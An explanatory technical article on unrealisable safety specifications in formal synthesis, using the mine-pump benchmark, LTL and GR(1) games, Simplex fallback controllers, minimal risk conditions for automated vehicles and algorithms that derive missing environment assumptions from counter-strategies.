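# Revising Unrealisable Safety Requirements in Autonomous Systems

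## What it means for a safety requirement to be unrealisable

Before building an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an unattended pump, engineers usually write down what it must and must not do. A *specification* is such a description in a formal language that software can check. It consists of *assumptions* about how the system's surroundings, its *environment*, behave, and *guarantees* that the system must make true whenever the assumptions hold. A specification is *realisable* if some controller can satisfy all the guarantees under every environment behaviour that the assumptions allow, and *unrealisable* if no controller can. Better programming cannot fix an unrealisable specification, so someone has to change the requirements, or change where and when the system operates.

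Ordinary rules can conflict too. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, take an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when they pass a parked vehicle, and another forbids them to cross a solid double white line. If a badly parked vehicle leaves too little room in a lane beside such a line, a driverless car cannot pass it without breaking one of the two rules.

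### The mine pump

A simpler case has only one thing to control. A pump removes water from a mine. If the water rises and the pump stays off, the mine floods. If the pump runs while there is methane in the air, it may cause an explosion. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this classic benchmark with three variables, each of them true or false at every time step. The environment sets *highwater* and *methane*, and the controller sets *pump*. The specification has four lines:

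- **High-water guarantee:** G(highwater → X pump). At every step, if the water is high, the pump is on at the next step.
- **Methane guarantee:** G(methane → X ¬pump). At every step, if methane is present, the pump is off at the next step.
- **Falling-water assumption:** G((Y pump ∧ pump) → X ¬highwater). If the pump was on at the previous step and is on now, the water is not high at the next step.
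- **No-coincidence assumption:** G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane). At every step, at least one of the two dangers is absent.

The notation is *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for statements about endless sequences of time steps. G ("globally") means "at every step from now on", F ("finally") means "at this step or some later one", X means "at the next step", and Y ("yesterday") means "at the previous step". As in ordinary logic, → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". A *behaviour* of the system and its environment together is one complete sequence of values for all the variables.

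Only four combinations of signals can occur at any step, so it is easy to list what each of them requires of the pump.

| Signals at this step | High-water guarantee | Methane guarantee | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | no constraint | no constraint | on or off |
| High water only | on | no constraint | on |
| Methane only | no constraint | off | off |
| Both | on | off | no setting fits |

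The no-coincidence assumption removes the last row. In each of the other rows, at least one pump setting satisfies both guarantees, and the controller receives the signals before it sets the pump. A fixed rule is therefore enough. The controller switches the pump off after methane, switches it on after high water, and otherwise leaves it off. This rule works in whatever order the signals arrive and for however long the pump operates, so the specification is realisable. The falling-water assumption would matter only if the specification also required the water to go down.

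Without the no-coincidence assumption, the environment can raise both signals at the first step, which requires the pump to be both on and off at the second. The falling-water assumption does not rule this out, because the pump has not yet run. No controller can satisfy both guarantees, so the specification is unrealisable.

A pump that never stops satisfies the high-water guarantee, and one that never starts satisfies the methane guarantee, so each guarantee is realisable on its own. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use the term *unrealisable core* for a part of a specification that is unrealisable even without the rest. Here the core consists of both guarantees together, so an engineer looking for a single faulty line will not find one.

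### Three ways for requirements to fail

Even without the no-coincidence assumption, many behaviours keep both guarantees. For example, if the water never rises and methane never appears, the pump can stay off. A specification is *satisfiable* if at least one behaviour makes all of it true, and *unsatisfiable* if none does, as when it requires the pump to be always on and always off. Without the no-coincidence assumption, the mine-pump specification is satisfiable but unrealisable, because whether the pump can keep both guarantees depends on what happens in the mine.

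Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, explained the difference between the two notions by contrasting inconsistency with clairvoyance. A requirement that an output be true and false at the same moment is inconsistent. A requirement that an output match a future input is consistent, since a lucky guess would meet it, but only a clairvoyant system could meet it every time. The pump case is slightly different because no setting is right once both signals are present, even if the system knew in advance that they were coming.

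The conflict can also arise when the pump's specification is realisable. Suppose the engineers keep the no-coincidence assumption and install the controller, and one day both sensors trip at once. The controller's logic was sound, but the assumption was false for this mine. As Georgescu and colleagues point out, the original specification then leaves the controller's behaviour undefined. They had included the assumption "for simplicity", which is reasonable in a benchmark but worrying in a mine. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues make the general point that a proof of correctness applies to the model, not the actual system.

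Software can detect an unsatisfiable or unrealisable specification before anyone builds the system, whereas a false assumption tends to come to light during operation, when the hazard is already present. These failures are connected because if engineers respond to the incident by deleting the false assumption, the remaining specification is unrealisable.

### Synthesis as a game

Realisability comes from research on *synthesis*, the automatic construction of a controller from its specification. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem for circuits in the 1960s. Michael Rabin solved it in 1969, as did Büchi and Landweber by a different method. By Pnueli's account, Wolper and Emerson each took up synthesis from temporal logic around 1981 and concluded that a specification is realisable exactly when it is satisfiable. Pnueli objected that the resulting controllers are acceptable only if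 the environment cooperates fully. If satisfiability were enough, the pump specification would count as realisable without its no-coincidence assumption, because the mine would be presumed never to produce both signals.

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, gave the problem its modern form, in which the controller must satisfy an LTL formula whatever the environment does. This can be pictured as a game between the system and its environment. In each round the environment sets the inputs and then the system sets the outputs, and the rounds continue forever. The system wins if the resulting behaviour satisfies the specification. A *strategy* is a rule that fixes a player's next move from the moves so far. If the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, the specification is realisable and the strategy is the controller. An environment such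 as a mine has no aims, but treating it as a hostile opponent covers every case, since a controller that meets the specification under the worst sequence of inputs also meets it under the rest.

If the system cannot win, the environment has a winning strategy, called a *counter-strategy*, that forces a broken guarantee whatever the system does. For the pump, the environment only has to raise both signals at the first step. Kress-Gazit and Torfah give a slower counter-strategy for an *arbiter*, a component that shares out access to a resource. Their arbiter must eventually grant every request, but must grant nothing while an external access signal is off. The environment makes one request and then keeps the access signal off for ever. In both cases a fixed list of inputs defeats every controller. Other counter-strategies have to react to the system's outputs. For example, if the system must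 move first and its output must always equal the environment's input, the environment has to look at each output and choose the opposite input. A fixed list would fail because some system would happen to match it.

A synthesis tool determines who wins the game by eliminating states, and the pump example is small enough to work through by hand. Each state is one combination of the three variables, so there are eight. (This leaves out the falling-water assumption, which would need an extra bit of memory and does not change who wins.) The tool first removes the two states in which both signals are present, because the requirements allow no pump setting after them. It then repeatedly removes every state from which the environment can force the game into a state already removed. Without the no-coincidence assumption, the environment can raise both signals from any state, so the other six states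 are removed too and the system loses. With the assumption, the environment cannot make that move, so the six states remain. They form the *winning region*, the set of states from which the system can always continue correctly.

### Safety properties, liveness properties and GR(1)

Elimination of this kind is enough for requirements such as the pump's, which a controller breaks at a definite moment, but other requirements have no such moment. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines the two kinds. A formula expresses a *safety property* if every behaviour that violates it has a finite beginning with no continuation that satisfies it. It expresses a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Safety is usually summarised as "something bad never happens" and liveness as "something good eventually happens".

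In logic, a "safety" property need not have anything to do with harm. "Never grant two requests at once" is a safety property of an arbiter on a computer chip, and violating it might spoil a data transfer without hurting anyone. A liveness property, on the other hand, may be what protects people. Georgescu and colleagues extend the pump specification with a requirement that high water always be cleared eventually. They raise a flag whenever the water is high and require GF ¬highwater_flag, where GF means "infinitely often". The requirement is meant to prevent a flood, but no finite record of the pump could prove a violation, because there is no deadline and the water might still go down later. The lack of a deadline also makes the requirement weak protection in practice, since miners need the water cleared in time.

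The new guarantee also made the specification unrealisable, because methane might persist forever, and then the pump would never run. Georgescu and colleagues had to add the assumption that the mine infinitely often has two consecutive steps without methane, GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane).

The kind of property involved affects what the system can do in a conflict. The car behind the badly parked vehicle can obey both of Singapore's rules, which are safety properties, by standing still. The requirements become unrealisable only when the car must also eventually reach its destination, which is a liveness property. The pump has no equivalent of standing still, because even switching it off violates a guarantee after high water.

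In the worst case, the running time of synthesis from unrestricted LTL grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For a formula of length *n*, it grows roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at *n* = 5. Pnueli attributed one exponential to translating the formula into an automaton that may have several possible next states, and the other to converting that automaton into one that has exactly one. He said this result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

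Bloem and colleagues found a way round it with a fragment of LTL called *GR(1)*, for "Generalised Reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) specification has an initial condition for each player, rules for each player's single steps (all four lines of the pump specification belong here), and liveness conditions in the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

If the environment makes each of the conditions a₁ to aₘ true infinitely often, the system must make each of g₁ to gₙ true infinitely often. A tool can solve the game in a number of steps proportional to *m* × *n* × *N*², where *N* is the number of game states and a step is an operation on a whole set of states. It needs fewer steps because each requirement in this restricted form already amounts to an automaton with one next state, so the tool can skip both translations. Some LTL requirements do not fit the form, however. The number of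 steps is polynomial in the number of states, but every additional true-or-false variable doubles the number of states. Even so, Bloem and colleagues synthesised controllers for two industrial designs of modest size, a data buffer from IBM and an arbiter for a standard on-chip bus, whereas most earlier work had handled only toy examples.

### What a controller must do after an assumption fails

GR(1) has a weakness that comes from its "if assumptions, then guarantees" form. The implication is true whenever an assumption is false, even if the guarantees are broken. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) set this out as a table of payoffs in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. Ordinary synthesis scores a behaviour 0 if the assumptions hold and a guarantee breaks, and 1 in every other case. Once an assumption has failed, the score is therefore the same whether or not the controller keeps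 its guarantees.

Their illustration is an air-traffic system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If a 100th plane arrives, a controller that stops serving all the planes is still formally correct. A sensible designer would want it to respond a little more slowly, or to keep only the extra plane waiting. Another of their examples is almost identical in structure to the mine pump. A system must grant two kinds of request but never both together, on the assumption that both never arrive together. If they do so once, the plain implication allows the system to ignore every later request. In the mine, one minute of high water with methane would permanently release the controller from both guarantees. It could leave the pump off during a flood the next month and still meet its specification. This could happen in practice, because a synthesis tool that looks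 for the smallest circuit may use this freedom.

A controller may even cause the environment assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and who then injures a player. In their formal version, the environment must keep sending requests forever but may not send a new one until it has received a grant, and the system must grant each request at the next step. If the system grants nothing, the environment cannot meet its assumption, so the implication from assumption to guarantee is true.

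GR(1) synthesis closes part of this gap by using a strict form of the implication, in which the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. The trick of withholding grants then fails, but it still works if the guarantee is a liveness property ("grant each request eventually"), because the system never reaches a step at which it has violated the guarantee before the environment violates an assumption. For the pump, the controller under this strict form must behave correctly up to the step at which both signals appear, and is unconstrained after that step.

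Bloem and colleagues discuss a different scoring, which gives the system a higher payoff for keeping its guarantees whether or not the assumptions hold. That would deal with the controller that stops keeping its guarantees after one bad minute. But one of the two guarantees still has to break during that minute, and the score would have to specify which. When the specification is unrealisable from the start, ordinary synthesis returns the verdict "unrealizable" and no controller, not even a best-effort one.

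### Weakening, and why realisability is not enough

A *repair* is a change to the assumptions, the guarantees or both that makes a specification realisable. Most repairs replace a formula with a weaker or stronger one. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) define these terms by set inclusion. If L(φ) is the set of all behaviours that satisfy a formula φ, then φ′ is strictly weaker than φ when L(φ′) contains all of L(φ) and at least one other behaviour. *Weakening* a formula therefore adds permitted behaviours, and *strengthening* it removes some.

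Take the pump without its no-coincidence assumption. One repair weakens the high-water guarantee to

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

Every behaviour that satisfied the old guarantee satisfies this one, and so do behaviours in which the pump stays off after both signals. The specification is now realisable, and the mine may flood. Another repair leaves the high-water guarantee alone and weakens the methane guarantee to

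G((methane ∧ ¬highwater) → X ¬pump).

This specification is also realisable, but the pump now runs in methane. Neither repaired specification includes the other, because each permits a response to the double signal that the other forbids. We therefore cannot rank them by inclusion of behaviours, although most people would firmly prefer to work underground with the first.

Repairs to the assumptions strengthen them instead, which removes moves from the environment and makes the game easier for the system. Restoring the no-coincidence assumption is a repair of this kind, but it changes nothing in the mine itself. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel warn that engineers may be tempted to choose assumptions because they make a controller possible, not because they describe the place where it will work.

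Weakening guarantees and adding assumptions can both make a specification realisable but useless. If every guarantee is replaced with "true", any behaviour satisfies the specification, including that of a pump with its power cable cut. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) points out that if an assumption is false, or if the system can make it false, the system can satisfy the specification vacuously, without doing what the guarantees were meant to secure. A realisable repair therefore always exists, and the open questions are which change is acceptable and who may accept it.

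When a specification is unrealisable, its owners can keep the requirement and either stop the system or restrict it to conditions where the conflict does not arise. They can also keep the guarantee and assume more about the environment, sometimes using algorithms that derive new assumptions from a counter-strategy. Or they can accept a weaker guarantee. A ranking fixed in advance may determine what to weaken, or the choice may be left to engineers who select from a tool's proposals or to an authority outside the developer.

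## Keep the requirement and stop or restrict the system

One response to an unrealisable specification is to keep its guarantees and change where, when or whether the system runs. On this view, if no controller can satisfy both of the pump's guarantees, the pump is unfit for that mine, and its owners should not rewrite the guarantees to make it pass.

A safety requirement matters most when obeying it is burdensome, which is also when its owners have the strongest motive to relax it. If they relax it whenever the system cannot comply, it ends up protecting nobody, because it only describes what the system would have done anyway. The miners who rely on the methane guarantee may never hear that it has changed.

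A fixed requirement is also easier to check. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) points out that a mathematical proof of safety sets out every assumption and step, so people outside the developer can scrutinise it. But a proof applies to one formula, so if the formula can change during operation, inspectors also have to verify whatever changes it.

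### Not deploying

The most drastic option is not to deploy the system at all. This works for a driverless car, which cannot hit anyone if it stays off the road. Replacing the pump's automatic controller with a human operator would not remove the conflict, because the operator would receive the same two signals at once and would have no correct setting either. The owners would instead have to ventilate the mine well enough to keep methane out, or close it.

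Some requirements are so strict that they rule out every useful deployment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), considers the demand that a driverless car never be involved in any accident. On any highway with more than two lanes, a car can end up where it cannot prevent others from hitting it, and avoiding all such places "amounts to staying in the parking lot". RSS instead formalises a duty of care, aiming for no accidents if every road user follows its rules. This guarantee is weaker than the original demand, but RSS's designers chose it before deployment, not under pressure from a failing system.

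### Narrowing the operational design domain

Developers can also restrict the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) in which they intend it to operate. Formally, this adds an assumption to the specification, but the operator can help make it true by keeping the system out of other conditions.

Suppose a car must never hit a stationary obstacle, and its sensors detect obstacles from 80 metres away. It takes one second to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared (m/s²). If *v* is its speed, *ρ* its response time and *b* its braking rate, it stops within

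d = vρ + v²/(2b).

This is the RSS following-distance formula for when the vehicle ahead is stationary and the car does not accelerate while it responds.

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car needs 120 metres to stop, 30 before it starts braking and 90 while braking. The environment can therefore win by placing an obstacle at the edge of the sensors' range, which the car hits at 20 m/s (72 km/h). If the specification also requires the car to cruise at 108 km/h, it is unrealisable. Faster software would not help, because even a car that responded instantly would need 90 metres to stop.

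At 20 m/s the car travels 20 metres while responding and another 40 while braking. It stops within 60 metres, so the requirement is realisable as long as no obstacle first appears closer than 80 metres. Setting *d* to 80 gives a maximum permissible speed of about 85 km/h. The owners have kept the rule against hitting obstacles unchanged by accepting a lower speed.

The permissible speed depends heavily on the conditions. The figures below are illustrative and come from the same formula, with speeds rounded down.

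| Conditions | Braking rate | Sensing range | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear air | 5 m/s² | 80 m | 85 km/h |
| Dry road, fog | 5 m/s² | 30 m | 46 km/h |
| Ice, clear air | 1 m/s² | 80 m | 42 km/h |
| Ice, fog | 1 m/s² | 30 m | 24 km/h |

A single limit that is safe in every row would hold the car to 24 km/h even on a dry, clear day. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, warn that such a worst-case rule is unlikely to produce a vehicle that people want to use. They propose dividing the domain into "micro" domains with strict bounds, so that engineers can prove the requirement separately in each. A UN working group on higher speeds for automated lane keeping has also discussed adapting speed when braking performance or detection range falls, according to a session report on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs.

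With micro-domains, it is still uncertain whether the car has identified the right row of the table. Overheated brakes or worn tyres can reduce its braking rate without the car detecting it. Conditions can also change faster than the car can respond. For example, a car that enters a fog bank at 85 km/h is immediately going almost 40 km/h too fast.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the original RSS formula, which compares only the two vehicles' stopping positions. If the rear car has much better brakes than the front car, it can hit the front car midway through the manoeuvre, even when its calculated stopping position is safely behind. They added a condition to cover this case. A fixed rule is easier to verify than a changing one, but the proof doesn't ensure safety if the formula is wrong.

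### Switching to a simpler controller

Restricting the domain works only if the system stays inside it. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) therefore argue that an automated vehicle needs strategies for staying within its domain throughout its operation. The National Law Review reports that draft British safety principles from June 2026 also call for strategies for when a vehicle may exceed its limits.

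Engineers often build such a strategy on the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Crenshaw, 2008). A Simplex system has a main controller, which performs well but may be too complex to verify, and a simpler *fallback controller* that engineers have verified. A *monitor* selects which one is in control. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

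The monitor must intervene before the main controller breaks a requirement. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies all the safety constraints at that moment. An admissible state is *recoverable* if the fallback controller can keep the system within the recoverable set for ever from that state.

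In a basic version of the switching rule, which Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm, the system repeats these steps:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which that action would lead.
3. If the predicted state is recoverable, the system carries out the action.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller chooses the action instead.

If the system starts in a recoverable state, it never leaves the recoverable set. The monitor accepts an action from the main controller only if it leads to a recoverable state, and the fallback controller by definition keeps a recoverable system recoverable. This holds for any main controller, including a neural network or a human pilot.

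The fallback must be able to take over from every state in which the monitor may trigger. For example, the car needs 60 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the monitor checks the distance to an obstacle every tenth of a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so the monitor must trigger at 62 metres or more. If the designers mistakenly set the threshold at 50 metres, the design is unsound, because the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) even when the monitor triggers at 50 metres and the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

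The monitor and the fallback must also run correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the computer that runs all three parts crashes, the guarantee no longer applies.

Finding the recoverable states can be difficult. Hobbs and colleagues work out the simple case of a vehicle that approaches a wall, responds at once and can brake at one unit of acceleration. Its state is recoverable exactly when the square of its speed is at most twice its distance from the wall, so the monitor only has to check this formula. For more complicated systems, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that it ends somewhere safe, such as at a standstill. Simulation takes computing time, and its errors tend to grow with the length of the manoeuvre. Engineers can instead calculate a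 set of recoverable states beforehand, but they usually have to leave out many recoverable states, so the fallback intervenes too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still describes this trade-off as the main constraint on switching rules.

This approach has saved lives. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

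Auto GCAS is nevertheless evidence that a safety requirement should sometimes yield. Its designers ranked "prevent collisions" below "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system does not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

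A fallback controller cannot guarantee an unrealisable specification either. The largest set of states that any fallback could keep safe corresponds to the winning region in a synthesis game. For the pump without its no-coincidence assumption, that region is empty, so no fallback can keep both guarantees. A *shield*, a component that overrides a learning agent's unsafe actions, would face the same problem on this pump. Georgescu and colleagues trace the shield back to Simplex. A fallback for an unrealisable specification therefore has to be designed for less than the original guarantees.

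### The minimal risk condition

In automated vehicles, the lesser aim is usually a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle cannot or should not continue its trip. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation.

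The name means only that the stop is meant to carry the least risk of the options available at that moment, and all of them may be bad. In an earlier simulation study, several of the same researchers considered a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that, on their assumptions, this fallback can be unsafe.

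*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to make such a stop, including power failures, flash ice and violent interference by passengers. The hard shoulder of a motorway usually carries the least risk. If the car stops in a traffic lane, a remote operator may have to decide whether to leave it there or move it despite a fault that could make it swerve into the next lane. Kröger and Brettin acknowledge that both options may be unacceptable. They worked through only five of these reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and assigned no real risk values to the outcomes, so their work does not establish how often this problem occurs.

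They suggest narrowing the operational design domain again. If stopping on some stretch of road would leave the car at unacceptable risk, the car should not drive there, even if it can handle the driving. Brettin and colleagues propose the same criterion for remote operation. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its domain and requests guidance from a remote operator. If the connection fails halfway through the site, the operator cannot control the car, and the automated system is in a place its developers never prepared it for. They would therefore allow remote operation only where a dedicated onboard system can bring the car to an adequate stop without the connection. Both proposals apply the Simplex condition to locations by allowing the vehicle to go only where its fallback works.

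### Stopping gives up a requirement too

Stopping a system can relax a requirement even when it looks like strict compliance. If the car behind the badly parked vehicle in the Singapore example waits forever, its owners have given up the requirement that it reach its destination, without recording the change. Slowing the car in the numerical example also relaxes a requirement, because the original specification required it to cruise at 108 km/h.

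Eberhart and colleagues make this kind of loss explicit. They consider a car that must pull over and stop at a chosen position, and they describe what each of its controllers achieves in the form

A : [P] α [Q] : G.

If P is true at the start and the assumption A holds throughout, the control program α keeps G true while it runs and finishes with Q true. While the other vehicles keep a constant speed, the first controller guarantees both that the car avoids collisions (G) and that it reaches its position (Q). If another vehicle changes speed, a second controller takes over. It needs weaker assumptions but guarantees only that the car avoids collisions, and the proof shows that arrival is no longer guaranteed.

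Defenders of stopping can reply that progress is not a safety requirement. A late arrival is an inconvenience, and no developer should accept a higher risk of collision to prevent it. This is a good reply when the system can remain stopped indefinitely without endangering anyone and nobody's safety depends on its work. A warehouse robot usually meets both conditions, as does a car in a parking bay with a healthy passenger. A car in a motorway lane fails the first, and an ambulance on its way to a patient fails the second. Some automated vehicles have done harm by stopping on public roads.

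Other systems have no safe stop. Hobbs and colleagues note that a ground vehicle can come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft may have to circle repeatedly as its fallback. It can circle only until its fuel runs low, and then it has to make progress towards a runway. An idle pump lets the mine flood, so making progress by clearing high water is itself a safety requirement.

The mine's owners might still achieve a safe stop by evacuating the miners as soon as both signals appear. If everyone got out in time, the pump could stay off and the flood would damage only property. This would keep the methane guarantee in full but replace the high-water guarantee with a promise that nobody is underground when the mine floods. That promise depends on alarms, exits and evacuation times, which the pump's specification doesn't cover.

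## Keep the guarantee and assume more about the environment

If high water and methane cannot occur together in the mine, its owners need neither close it nor plan an evacuation. Perhaps all the gas comes from a dry upper gallery with its own ventilation. On this view, most unrealisable specifications contain the right guarantees but omit a fact about the environment. The repair is to add that fact as an assumption and leave every guarantee unchanged.

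Engineers easily miss assumptions because they usually have only a rough model of the environment at the design stage (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2013). *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016) adds that imprecise specifications often describe an over-ideal system, whose environment always behaves as expected. For example, an engineer may take it for granted that people press lift buttons, and so not write it down.

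### Removing moves from the game

*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, gives a general method for finding the missing assumption. The method works on the synthesis game and has two steps, one for safety and one for liveness properties.

The first step computes the states from which the system and the environment could still satisfy the specification if they cooperated. It then forbids every environment move that leads out of this set. For the pump without its no-coincidence assumption, any state with both signals lies outside the set because no pump setting can follow it, so the algorithm forbids the environment from raising both signals together. This restriction is the no-coincidence assumption, except that it applies only until the controller breaks a guarantee.

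Forbidding as few environment moves as possible can give a worse result. Suppose a system must answer every signal at the next step but must never answer twice in a row, so it fails if two signals arrive in a row. Forbidding one move in this game is enough, and there are two ways to do it. One permits only a controller that never answers, and the other also bans any answer without a signal. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that the assumption never exclude a behaviour in which the safety part of the specification still holds. Exactly one smallest set of moves meets this condition, and the algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

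Some guarantees can fail even though no single environment move is fatal. In the extended pump specification, where high water must always clear eventually, methane at one step does no lasting harm, because the air may clear at the next. The controller fails if methane persists for ever or keeps returning before the pump has run for two steps in a row. The second step therefore adds *fairness conditions*. Each condition requires the environment to make a particular move infinitely often if the game infinitely often reaches the state where that move starts.

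The computationally hard step is the second, finding the smallest sufficient set of fair moves. It is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every game. The proof encodes 3SAT as a game. 3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the game, each variable has one state for "true" and one for "false", and the environment can leave each state by a good move or a bad one. The environment first picks a variable or a clause. The system then picks one of the states that belong to it, and needs the environment to make the good move from there.

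Suppose there are *n* variables and the assumption may make only *n* moves fair. Each variable then needs exactly one fair move, because the environment would otherwise pick a variable that has none. Choosing which of a variable's two states gets the fair move sets the variable's truth value. Every clause must also contain a state with a fair move, which happens exactly when the chosen values satisfy the clause. A fast way to find the smallest set of fair moves would therefore also solve the puzzle fast.

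Chatterjee and colleagues settle for a *locally minimal* set of fair moves. Their algorithm starts with every environment move in the set and removes moves one at a time as long as the system still wins. Every move left in the final set is needed, but removing moves in a different order might have led to a smaller set. To test each set, the algorithm replaces the environment's fair choices with random ones, because a random choice repeated forever picks every option infinitely often with probability 1.

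A weakest sufficient assumption may not exist, so even an unlimited search could not always find one. Suppose a controller must either keep a switch on until a first signal arrives or keep it off until a second one arrives. The controller can succeed if we assume that the first signal will arrive, or if we assume that the second will. Assuming only that one or the other will arrive is too weak, because the controller has to set the switch before it can know which.

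The resulting assumptions can also be hard to read, which makes it difficult for engineers to confirm that a real environment satisfies them. For a small specification with request, cancel and grant signals, the algorithm produced an automaton that Chatterjee and colleagues could not write as an LTL formula.

### Proposing assumptions from counter-strategies

Alur and colleagues restrict the search to short formulas in GR(1) form, which people can read. Their method is a loop:

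1. The synthesis tool looks for a controller. If it finds one, the loop ends.
2. If not, the tool computes a counter-strategy in the form of a graph.
3. The algorithm collects statements that are true of every run through this graph.
4. It negates one of them and adds the result as an assumption, so the environment can no longer follow the counter-strategy without breaking an assumption. The loop then returns to the first step.

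The statements have three forms: "eventually *p* forever", "eventually *p*", and "eventually *p*, with *q* at the next step". Their negations are "infinitely often not *p*", "never *p*", and "never *p* with *q* at the next step", all of which GR(1) allows as assumptions.

The pump example needs only one round. Without the no-coincidence assumption, the counter-strategy raises both signals at the first step. The engineer's choice of which variables may appear in the new assumption determines the candidate.

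| Variables selected | True of every run | Candidate assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| *highwater*, *methane* | F(highwater ∧ methane) | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) | the dangers never coincide |
| *methane* | F methane | G ¬methane | there is never any methane |
| *highwater* | F highwater | G ¬highwater | the water never rises |

All three candidates make the specification realisable, though the last two would be absurd assumptions for a mine that needs this pump. Alur and colleagues note that selecting fewer variables gives simpler formulas, but these may restrict the environment more.

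One of their examples takes several rounds. A system receives *request* and *clear* signals and sets *grant* and *valid*. It must eventually grant every request, must not grant at the step after a clear or a grant, must keep *valid* off while *clear* is on, and must issue a valid grant infinitely often. The example starts with no assumptions about the environment.

In the first round, the environment wins by always keeping both its signals on, which forces *valid* to stay off. The candidate GF ¬request excludes this counter-strategy, but the specification is still unrealisable because the environment can drop the request from time to time while keeping *clear* on. The obvious next candidate, GF ¬clear, is not enough either. A valid grant requires *clear* to be off at that step and the one before, so the environment can win by turning *clear* on at every other step. The extended pump specification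 needed two consecutive steps without methane for a similar reason.

The search found several sufficient repairs. Two of them remove the conflict by keeping *clear* off permanently, and Alur and colleagues concede that this may not be what the designer intended. Another assumes that *request* is off infinitely often and that, whenever *request* is off, *clear* is off at that step and the next. The search tries short combinations first and stops at a depth that the user sets. Any repair it returns makes the specification realisable, but it may miss some repairs.

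Alur and colleagues also tested the method on a lift that must keep visiting all three floors but may go up only when someone has pressed a button. The lift cannot do this if nobody ever presses one. The tool generated three candidate assumptions, and two of them worked. One was that someone presses a button infinitely often, and the other was that someone presses one after every step without a press.

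In another test with a known right answer, they took the specification of a standard on-chip bus, deleted its assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often, and ran the tool on the rest. The tool recovered the deleted assumption after one counter-strategy and five candidates. This is good evidence that a missing assumption can sometimes be reconstructed from the specification alone. However, the tool also proposed a repair under which one device never requests the bus after the first step, and only someone who knew what the bus was for could reject it.

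### Faster searches and shorter repairs

A full counter-strategy can be a very large graph. In *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*, Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) developed a compact version annotated with explanations of how the environment forces a violation. They evaluated it on 14 unrealisable specifications for Lego robots and on benchmarks from earlier work. In most cases it was much smaller than the full counter-strategy, and they computed it orders of magnitude faster.

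Maoz, Ringert and Shalom (2019) then built two repair algorithms. One derives assumptions from the compact counter-strategy and can produce many different repairs, but sometimes finds none. The other works directly on the specification and finds a repair whenever one exists, but returns only one. They report that the algorithms perform and scale better than earlier tools. Getting only one repair is a drawback for a safety requirement, because the engineers would have no alternative to compare it with if it happened to be "there is never any methane".

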